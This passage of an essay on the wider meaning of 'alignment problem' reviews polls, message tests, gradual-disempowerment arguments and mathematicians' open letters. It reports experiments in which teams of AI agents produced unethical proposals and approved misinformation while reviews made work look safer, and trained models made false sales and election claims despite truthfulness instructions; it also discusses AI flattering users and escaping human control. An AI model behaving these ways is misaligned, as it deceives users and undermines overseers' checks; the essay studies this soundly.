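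The researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures the evidence favoured no difference between the versions, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive.

The articles about recommender systems are the most relevant here, because removing the human terms could mean naming the company as the one acting. One version called the systems "smart engines" that influence what people buy, while the other said that "companies use them to strongly influence" it. The evidence still favoured no difference in how much readers blamed the developer or the software, or in how much they worried about losing control. This is some reason to doubt that a casual reader would think differently about AI after hearing that a company, rather than its algorithm, is misaligned.

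Another group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The group was small and answered different questions about control before and after reading, so the study may have missed a real change. Still, making people dislike AI in general seems easier to do in one sitting than giving them a specific belief about what could go wrong.

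Wording has affected people's opinions on other subjects. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, recounts earlier experiments in which people read about crime as either a virus infecting a city or a beast preying on it. Those who read the virus version were more inclined to favour rehabilitating offenders over punishing them. Each metaphor hints at a remedy. "Misaligned" may too, since it suggests a mechanism that somebody could adjust, whereas "greedy" suggests a culprit. If so, calling companies misaligned might affect what people want done about them more than what they believe about AI.

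Campaigners have mostly tested whole messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for presenting AI safety to the public through everyday concerns. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants answered 15 questions, each of which required them to choose the most and least compelling of four messages instead of rating each one.

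Of the six message themes, jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Inequality did poorly too, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it most strongly. Its poor result is a problem for anyone who hopes to win over the general public by presenting AI risk as a fault of capitalism, as Rosenstein and Couldry do, because inequality is the theme closest to their argument.

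The test measured which messages people preferred, but nobody checked whether they then signed or joined anything. In focus groups, people anxious about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also did not measure understanding. Someone could sign a petition about AI and jobs without ever having heard that an AI system might resist correction.

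Trippenbach and colleagues also drew on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. The researchers inferred that many people see AI as part of a system that is already failing them. If this is right, the public will easily accept that AI companies are misaligned, but may learn little from being told so.

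They also suspect that much of the population cannot engage with the prospect of extinction at all. Results from a talk at Harvard in March 2026 count somewhat against this. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI threatens human survival and then discuss objections with Kestin. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

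The survey had no control group, and one of the two researchers had just spent an evening trying to persuade the participants. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The result is evidence that some newcomers will follow a direct argument about extinction, but this audience was unlike most people, who would never have bought the book or gone to the talk.

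### Who has heard of the alignment problem

Even some AI experts do not know the term "alignment problem" well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sent a survey to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference. Of the 111 who replied, 33% had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

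People who care about AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may have been higher. Familiarity has probably grown since then. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because learning the concepts makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

Field asked people how well they knew the term, but not what they thought it meant. No poll appears to have asked the general public either question. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports on a survey about alignment in Germany and the United States, but it supplies its own definition of alignment as how well AI systems meet public expectations about safety, fairness and social values. It also counts accuracy as one type of alignment, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong is misaligned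 in this sense. The study is better evidence of how loosely academics now use the word than of how the public understands it.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of American adults felt in March 2026 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in general. The share had been 47% in April 2025, so a year of heavy news coverage had not made people feel better informed.

Sartori's worry about stretched concepts assumes that readers start with a clear meaning, which the new usage then blurs. Specialists do start with one, or several. But someone who first hears of the alignment problem in an article about Facebook has no older meaning to confuse it with. The risk is that this person will take the company as the standard case, and that a later warning about AI will sound like another complaint about Facebook.

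### Public concern in autumn 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026, whatever words they had heard. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

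Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

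So the wider use of "alignment problem" has not prevented most Americans from worrying about extinction. We can't tell from these polls whether the usage raised that worry, lowered it or had no effect, because the pollsters did not ask which arguments or phrases people had come across. AI systems had also become far more capable during the year, and employees had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety that same month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the AP-NORC poll, mentions that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns. Any of these could have moved opinion more than a change in vocabulary.

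Comparing polls over time is also difficult. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same share as in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion on the pace. Opinion may have been steady, or the different questions may have hidden a change.

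Polls show a clearer trend when they separate people by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Someone who favours the institutional sense could point out that liberals, who have grown more worried, are also the most likely audience for essays about misaligned capitalism.

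The pattern fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have been enough to turn liberals against the industry. Liberals may also have disliked AI first and found the essays appealing afterwards. To distinguish these explanations, pollsters would have to ask the same people over several years what they think of AI and what they have read about it.

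### Whether a familiar example alarms people or reassures them

People who compare AI to companies hope that the familiar example will make an unfamiliar danger believable. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gives a reason to think people need such help. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he argued that discussion of the danger focuses too much on machines that escape human control. People are used to technology that someone is ultimately in charge of, and if they find a rogue machine implausible, they may conclude that there is no existential risk at all.

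Nielsen thought this was a mistake, because the basic danger is the power such systems would give to whoever or whatever directs them. In one of his scenarios, a doomsday cult asks an obedient ASI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

He used companies to answer another common objection, that people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. He asked whether they could turn off Facebook or X if those platforms proved bad for society. Too many people depend on them, and powerful interests have grown up around them. A listener who doubts that a machine would fight for its survival can still recognise this obstacle, because it doesn't require the software to intend anything.

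Nielsen did not recommend calling companies misaligned. He thought the field already paid too much attention to alignment, which helps AI companies sell their products and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He offered no survey data on how many people dismiss the risk for the reason he gave. Some experts do hold the belief he was answering. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". But Quinnipiac's 73% suggests that by late 2026 most Americans no longer dismissed the risk, whether or not they could explain it.

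The opposite prediction comes from an online discussion about the "mom test", which asks whether an argument for AI risk would convince the writer's mother, who has no background in the subject. One participant thought that comparing AI with companies fails the test because ordinary people complain about greedy executives and unpaid taxes but do not expect companies to overthrow the government or murder people who refuse to buy their products. They see companies as "leeches, not lions", so someone who hears that AI is like a company will assume that the problem is hard but basically manageable.

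Another participant replied that companies are much deadlier than this. Tobacco kills about seven million people a year, and fossil fuel companies threaten civilisation. People notice such harms when a relative gets lung cancer or a forest burns near their home, even if the harms may seem too slow and spread out to frighten anyone.

The reply rightly corrects the idea that companies are harmless, but it does not fully answer the objection. A person can be horrified by the tobacco industry and still expect warning labels, taxes and lawsuits to keep it in check. AI safety researchers need people to understand that these remedies might stop working with an AI system, because it may be faster and harder to confine than any company. A familiar example will tend to leave that out unless the writer adds it.

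Participants in related discussions suggested ways to explain AI risk. One was to describe firms that become more and more automated until they drive extreme climate change, with no human able or willing to stop them. This keeps the familiar company but removes the people who currently restrain it. Another was to ask listeners whether they had ever played a sport or game against somebody who totally outclassed them. That example conveys superior ability, which the comparison with companies conveys least well, and it avoids bringing in opinions about capitalism.

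### How researchers could test the phrase

People who use company examples change both the comparison and the vocabulary, and an experiment could separate their effects. Researchers would write four short texts of equal length, all describing the program that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing a boat race. Two texts would add a company that hit its target at the public's expense, and the other two would add a second AI system. Within each pair, one text would call the fault an "alignment problem" and the other would describe it in plain words. The experiment should use several different companies as examples, so that the result does not depend on how people feel about one of them, such as Purdue Pharma.

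The questions asked afterwards matter as much as the texts. Nielsen's argument implies that readers of the company example should find loss of control more believable. If the sceptic in the "mom test" discussion is right, they should also be more confident that existing laws and regulators can cope. The same reader might therefore understand the danger better but worry about it less, which a survey that asked only about concern would miss. A better survey would test understanding with new cases, ask separately whether governments could handle the problem, and have people divide a fixed budget between loss of control and other risks. Dividing a budget would force people to prioritise some risks over others, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not.

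Any effect of a single phrase is likely to be small. Hou and colleagues had about 350 readers for each style of wording, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants in total, roughly the size of Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between people who read about a company and people who did not. They would need several times as many to find out whether the phrase has a different effect when a company is the example, or whether liberals and conservatives react differently to it.

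Researchers should also question the same people again some weeks later, because a single session cannot capture how views change over time. People may forget a paragraph they read for a survey, but those who see companies called misaligned in the news every week may slowly come to think of AI in the same way.

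## Research that grew from the wider meaning

The phrase "alignment problem" may still be useful to researchers who apply it to institutions, whatever its effect on the general public. If it is, they should by now have learned something about advanced AI that studying only a single AI system and its operator would have missed. The main candidates for such a lesson are an argument about economies and governments that no longer need people, and two experiments in which AI systems behaved worse after researchers put them into something like a company or a market.

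### What keeps institutions on people's side

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) used "alignment" for both AI systems and whole societies, meaning the degree to which a system gives people what they want. By that standard, they considered modern economies, states and cultures fairly well aligned, though they did not claim that these systems were just. They asked what keeps them aligned.

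People control institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues thought institutions' need for people mattered more, though it is less visible. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer has money to spend because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

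Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse an order. The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. But this isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Cultures depend on people too. Until recently only people could pass ideas on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

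David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, summed up the argument in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

AI could end that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work, people would have few other tasks to move to. This could go badly even if no AI system seized power. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would face similar pressure from other states.

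People might get richer while it happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 90 of them. If it grows to 10,000 and people receive 500, their income has more than quintupled but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the price of land and energy rises a hundredfold too, those 500 units buy only as much of them as 5 did before. People could then struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich world, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment. Duvenaud expected this phase to come late, after the machine economy had doubled enough times for some basic resource to run short.

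Trouble in one institution would spread to others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy may also move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the market but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The loss could be irreversible, because strikes and revolts work only against somebody who needs the people taking part. Kulveit and colleagues thought the process could end in human extinction, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

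### Who would lose power, and to whom

The researcher Tom Davidson agreed that most people could lose influence this way, but doubted that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he pointed out that if AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. He also could not see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control, since truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. He guessed that all humans losing power even though technical alignment is solved was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

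Duvenaud and his colleagues replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in His Majesty's name, but the king has little say over the rates or the spending. Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

A critic in the same online discussion objected that English kings lost power through war and revolution. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and James II was overthrown in a revolution. That looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. The objection seems right about kings, but it does not apply to the aristocrats, many of whom declined without a revolution. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not live indefinitely on a small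 share of a vast economy.

The two sides also disagreed about how much keeping people in charge would hurt a group's ability to compete. One author imagined two rival teams of humans and AI systems. The first team tells its AI only to make the team as powerful as possible, while the second adds that its humans must stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would win and that its humans would end up without power. A critic answered that the second team's AI could use the same strategy as the first and still let its humans decide how to use what it gained, with almost no disadvantage. Making the AI trustworthy enough to do this might delay the team, but only once.

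The outcome depends heavily on who is right. A team that loses 10% of its strength once stays at 90% of its rival's strength, while one that falls behind by 1% every week will be at about 35% after two years. Neither side offered measurements, and the answer may differ between, say, a software company and an army.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "alignment". Davidson thought that solving alignment would remove most of the danger. One author replied that this was true only if "solving alignment" meant something as broad as solving AI safety. If it meant that AI does what its developer wants, the danger would remain. An AI system that faithfully serves a government department may put the department's interests ahead of those of citizens, or even of the minister nominally in charge. Davidson found the clarification useful but still disagreed. The two sides had argued for a while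 about different things because they used the same word for software and for states.

Davidson also tried to build a stronger version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 AI companies compete for customers, and people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't quite honest. This scenario requires both a moderate failure of alignment in the narrow sense and a market that rewards it.

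Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance, and that all their feedback loops make matters worse. Jedlička argued that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore provoke a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

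AP-NORC's finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast somewhat supports this objection. Duvenaud expected resistance, but he thought governments facing millions of unemployed protesters would restrict the protesters' freedoms. That reply applies best once most jobs are gone. Until then people can still strike and vote, so resistance has its best chance early, the period the paper describes least.

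Others have since built on the argument. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions that prize speed will come to treat human deliberation as a source of delay and cut it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for smaller signs of disempowerment in how people use language models now, such as distorted beliefs or value judgements that are not really the user's own. It suggests a link to the larger scenario. If teams of people and AI express values that people alone would not, and are also cheaper, those values will shape more and more important work. Researchers can at least look for that difference in values today.

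### When well-behaved agents form a company

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of well-behaved AI agents can still behave badly, as a company of well-meaning people can. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that ran on the same model. Most of the lead researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

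In ten of the tasks, the team was a consulting firm whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another to produce a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so that the client's problem had a tempting but harmful solution. One client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits. In the real case, Countrywide Financial had been accused of doing this through discriminatory lending. A language model graded each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave.

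The other two tasks were for a team of programmers. One was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Here the researchers could run the finished program and count the false stories it recommended or the cases it missed.

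With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. They refused more often, and refusals scored high on ethics, but they still led by 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. On a task about selling painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human raters judged a sample of 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

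The transcripts suggest why. A single agent had to consider the whole problem, but an agent responsible only for financial projections tended to leave ethics out. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that promoted misinformation, and the colleague approved it without comment despite having designed a more balanced method itself. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests, so having a reviewer made the work look safer than it was.

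Better training of the individual agents helped a great deal on some tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents did, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendation, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount with the newer model, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, but two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

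Shen and colleagues have therefore shown that good behaviour by one agent does not guarantee good behaviour by a team, but not that teams are always worse. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. The researchers also tried 90 consulting firms, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy. This made little difference to the ethics scores, so reorganising the agents may not fix the problem.

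### When customers and voters do the training

A market can also change how an AI system behaves by rewarding whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. Moloch is Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everybody worse off. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each one, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred.

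The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The trained model then competed against the untrained one, and another language model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

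| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

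One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Counting those, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and less misleading.

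The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen, which had gone through a different version of the training. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, which would still be a lot of false posts on a large platform.

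In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, human participants preferred the trained version of Llama 520 times, or 56.2%. This confirms that the persuasion worked outside the simulation, for one model and one task. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the harm comes from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind.

In both experiments, an AI system violated standards that its makers or users had set. Shen's teams departed from principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and El and Zou's models disobeyed an instruction to be truthful. These are close to alignment failures in the narrow sense, but an institution caused them. A developer who tested only single agents, or tested a model only before a business had trained it on customers' reactions, would have missed them.

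### Three proposals for building better institutions

Several researchers have tried to build a programme of work on the institutional sense. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes powerful institutions as "alignment systems" that could use technology to learn the wishes of the people they affect. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. Their co-authors include Duvenaud and Ivan Vendrov, the latter of whom proposed work on social media feeds in 2019.

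A "stack" here means layers of institutions, each of which passes information about people to the next. For example, a social media user wants meaningful connection with friends. The feed records this as engagement, the company records it as daily active users, and it reaches the stock market as quarterly revenue. Each layer may do its job well with the information it receives, but what reaches the top no longer includes anything about the user's friendships.

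Edelman and colleagues blame how engineers and economists represent what people want. A list of preferences records that someone chose to scroll for three hours, but not whether they value scrolling or are addicted to it. A written instruction, such as "be helpful", can be interpreted in too many ways. They propose "thick models of value", which would also record why something matters to a person and how it fits with their other values. If someone asked about health, an assistant with such a model might find out that they wanted vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life.

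The paper sketches uses in five areas, including negotiation between AI agents and democratic regulation, but in comparing approaches it calls thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Better information would do little about a company that knowingly harms its users, like the second Mark in Korinek and Balwit's story. Someone would also have to decide which of a person's wishes count as values, and that would be a considerable power to give a platform or a government.

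LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, offers a way to diagnose failures instead. He starts from the principal–agent problem and separates three sources of trouble: the system may have the wrong objective, the people relying on it may be unable to see or check what it does, or it may serve some of the people involved at the expense of others. Fixing one does not fix the rest. In predictive policing, for instance, arrest records are a poor proxy for crime, and the neighbourhoods that suffer from the errors have the least access to the system and so the least chance of correcting it.

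LaCroix concludes that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions must keep deciding whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The emphasis on information is useful, because discussions of misaligned companies usually concentrate on bad goals. But he also says that an AI system's values are programmed and that it has none of its own. That is hard to reconcile with a worry central to the narrow sense, that training may give a system goals its developers did not choose. He presents the framework as a conceptual contribution and has not tested whether people who use it find more faults or fix them faster.

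The third proposal applies economics to the internal design of an AI system. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares today's training methods to a city that keeps order only by having police watch everyone. A city with property rights and contracts needs fewer police, because people usually do better by cooperating than by fighting. Chai would build an AI system from five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. The modules would compete for computing resources, and the design should make good behaviour the most advantageous strategy for each one. People would decide which modules exist, set the terms of the competition and monitor the result.

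Chai accepts that no such design can guarantee good behaviour, and aims only to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, easy to detect and possible to correct. Chai argues for the proposal but does not test it experimentally. The system would also need some measure of each module's performance, and that measure would be another proxy, which is the problem the proposal sets out to solve. Shen and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because dividing work among their agents made ethical constraints easier to lose. The comparison is loose, though, since those agents cooperated instead of competing.

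### Which results needed the shared vocabulary

Economists and political scientists had developed most of the ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment* before Kulveit and colleagues combined them. The paper cites a 1987 book on rentier states and a 2018 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI that drives wages down until people cannot afford necessities. Within AI safety, Christiano had warned in 2019 of a slow catastrophe caused by pursuing whatever we can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that trade mainly with one another until they have no reason to protect people.

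Kulveit and colleagues added an account of how these pieces fit together, especially the idea that a remedy in one institution can weaken another. Describing societies as "aligned" probably helped them ask why institutions serve people at all, and it put the answer in terms AI safety researchers already used. A political economist could have asked the same question in terms of dependence and bargaining power, without the confusion over what "solving alignment" would mean.

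The experiments depended on the vocabulary even less. El and Zou mention that economists call this kind of situation a market failure, and cite work from 1920 and 1960. Their result is also an instance of Goodhart's law. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses ordinary economic terms to explain why an agent supervising a team of other agents may lose track of them. Each agent can hold only a limited amount of text in memory, so a subordinate has information that its supervisor has never seen. Someone starting from that explanation could easily have designed Shen and colleagues' experiment. Full-stack alignment depends most on the wider meaning, since its whole aim is to treat AI systems and institutions as one problem. It also has the least evidence behind it so far.

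The wider meaning has therefore helped research, though modestly. It encouraged people who knew how to test AI systems to look at companies and markets, where economists had expected problems for a century. The results apply to advanced AI in particular, because they come from comparing the ethics of one AI worker with those of 16 copies of it, which economists could not do with a human worker.

None of this research measured what the public thinks. A paper can change how a few hundred specialists work without reaching anyone else, and a widely shared headline about "misaligned" AI companies could mislead people even if the experiment behind it was sound. The papers also can't show whether this work took money or time from research on loss of control. Duvenaud has worked on both, and he led a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment. He told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of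 control was still massively underfunded, and that how to align a civilisation was even more neglected relative to its importance, though much harder to make progress on. He thought the most likely future was one in which people gradually give up some of their influence and then lose the rest to an AI system that nobody managed to align.

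## Alliances and open letters as test cases

Unlike researchers adopting a term, campaigners need other people to join them. If frame extension works for AI safety, people who worry about advanced AI should be able to win allies by describing the danger as a kind of problem those allies already face. Open letters are a rough test of this, because each has a fixed text, a list of signatories and usually a demand. A letter would be a clear success for the institutional sense if it used that sense, attracted signatories from outside AI safety, and asked for something that would reduce a danger specific to advanced AI, such as loss of control. The most prominent letter to use it attracted thousands of outside signatories but made no such request.

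### The mathematicians' declaration

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and was among the hardest in mathematics. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration, which Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Tao explained that the declaration followed a week of discussions, and that the medallists had skipped wider consultation because they thought the situation was urgent. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reported that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before. Tao now thought companies were racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

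The medallists wrote that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "are severely misaligned", and they placed this among "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and the whole of society. This is misalignment in the institutional sense, between what companies want and what a profession wants. Nothing had gone wrong in the narrow sense, because OpenAI wanted its system to solve a famous problem and it did.

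The medallists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians have long used famous problems to measure how well they understand a subject, because anyone who solved one almost certainly had new ideas. Colleagues would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a company can mass-produce proofs, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding. The medallists feared that understanding might even fall. Senior mathematicians often suggest problems to students to build their skills, and a hurried announcement leaves no time to explain a new method or to credit the people whose earlier work it uses.

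This is Goodhart's law, and the medallists applied it more carefully than most writers who call a company misaligned. They named the proxy, the goal behind it and the people whose goal it is. But they also used "misalignment" for a gap between what people get from AI and their original reason for using it. A mathematician who learns less by having a chatbot finish a proof has this problem even if no company is chasing headlines, and rules for AI companies would do little to change that habit.

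The medallists asked mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the issues urgently, but proposed no specific rules. They wrote that the outcome would depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology", which assumes that humans will control it, and many AI safety researchers doubt that. Their wider fear was that people in many fields would lose sight of what their work was for. That fear is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a system that resists correction, though the medallists did not suggest that people would lose power over their institutions.

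Other mathematicians had been more concrete. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, called for much more public oversight of the AI industry and for public computing facilities as an alternative to companies' systems, according to The Next Web. In September, another group launched the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) to protect the subject from "the jaws of AI companies". Its members publicly promise not to work for those companies or publish AI-generated text. Of these measures, only public oversight might also help people keep control of advanced AI.

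The medallists may have added the word "misaligned" to an argument that mathematicians were already making. One supporter on the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page quotes the "tool and proxy" sentence as part of that earlier text.

### Mathematicians who disagreed

By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not, although he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) accepted that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that taking repeated differences of other powers also leads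 to a constant. When teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better because he had discovered the pattern himself.

But Gowers did not accept that understanding is the primary goal and problem-solving only a means to it. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, others solve problems in order to understand, and many fall in between. Gowers thought this variety had been good for the subject and did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the dispute might leave the profession bitterly divided.

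His objection shows a difficulty with using the institutional sense to build alliances. Calling a company misaligned with a community requires stating what the community wants, and any statement specific enough to be useful will leave some members out. Korinek and Balwit tried to avoid this by counting only goals on which people broadly agree. The medallists probably thought they had found such a goal, and 7,200 signatures suggest that many colleagues agreed. Even so, they lost a prominent ally who shared their alarm but rejected their account of the goal.

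Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains criticism from two other mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even about what counts as a proof. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. Nguyen thought that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that would itself be a discovery.

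Nguyen compared this to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by satellites. The comparison works for people who only want the answer, such as a sailor, who loses nothing important by not knowing how to calculate longitude. But the medallists were concerned about people who have to think of the next question, and Nguyen did not explain how those people would get their training.

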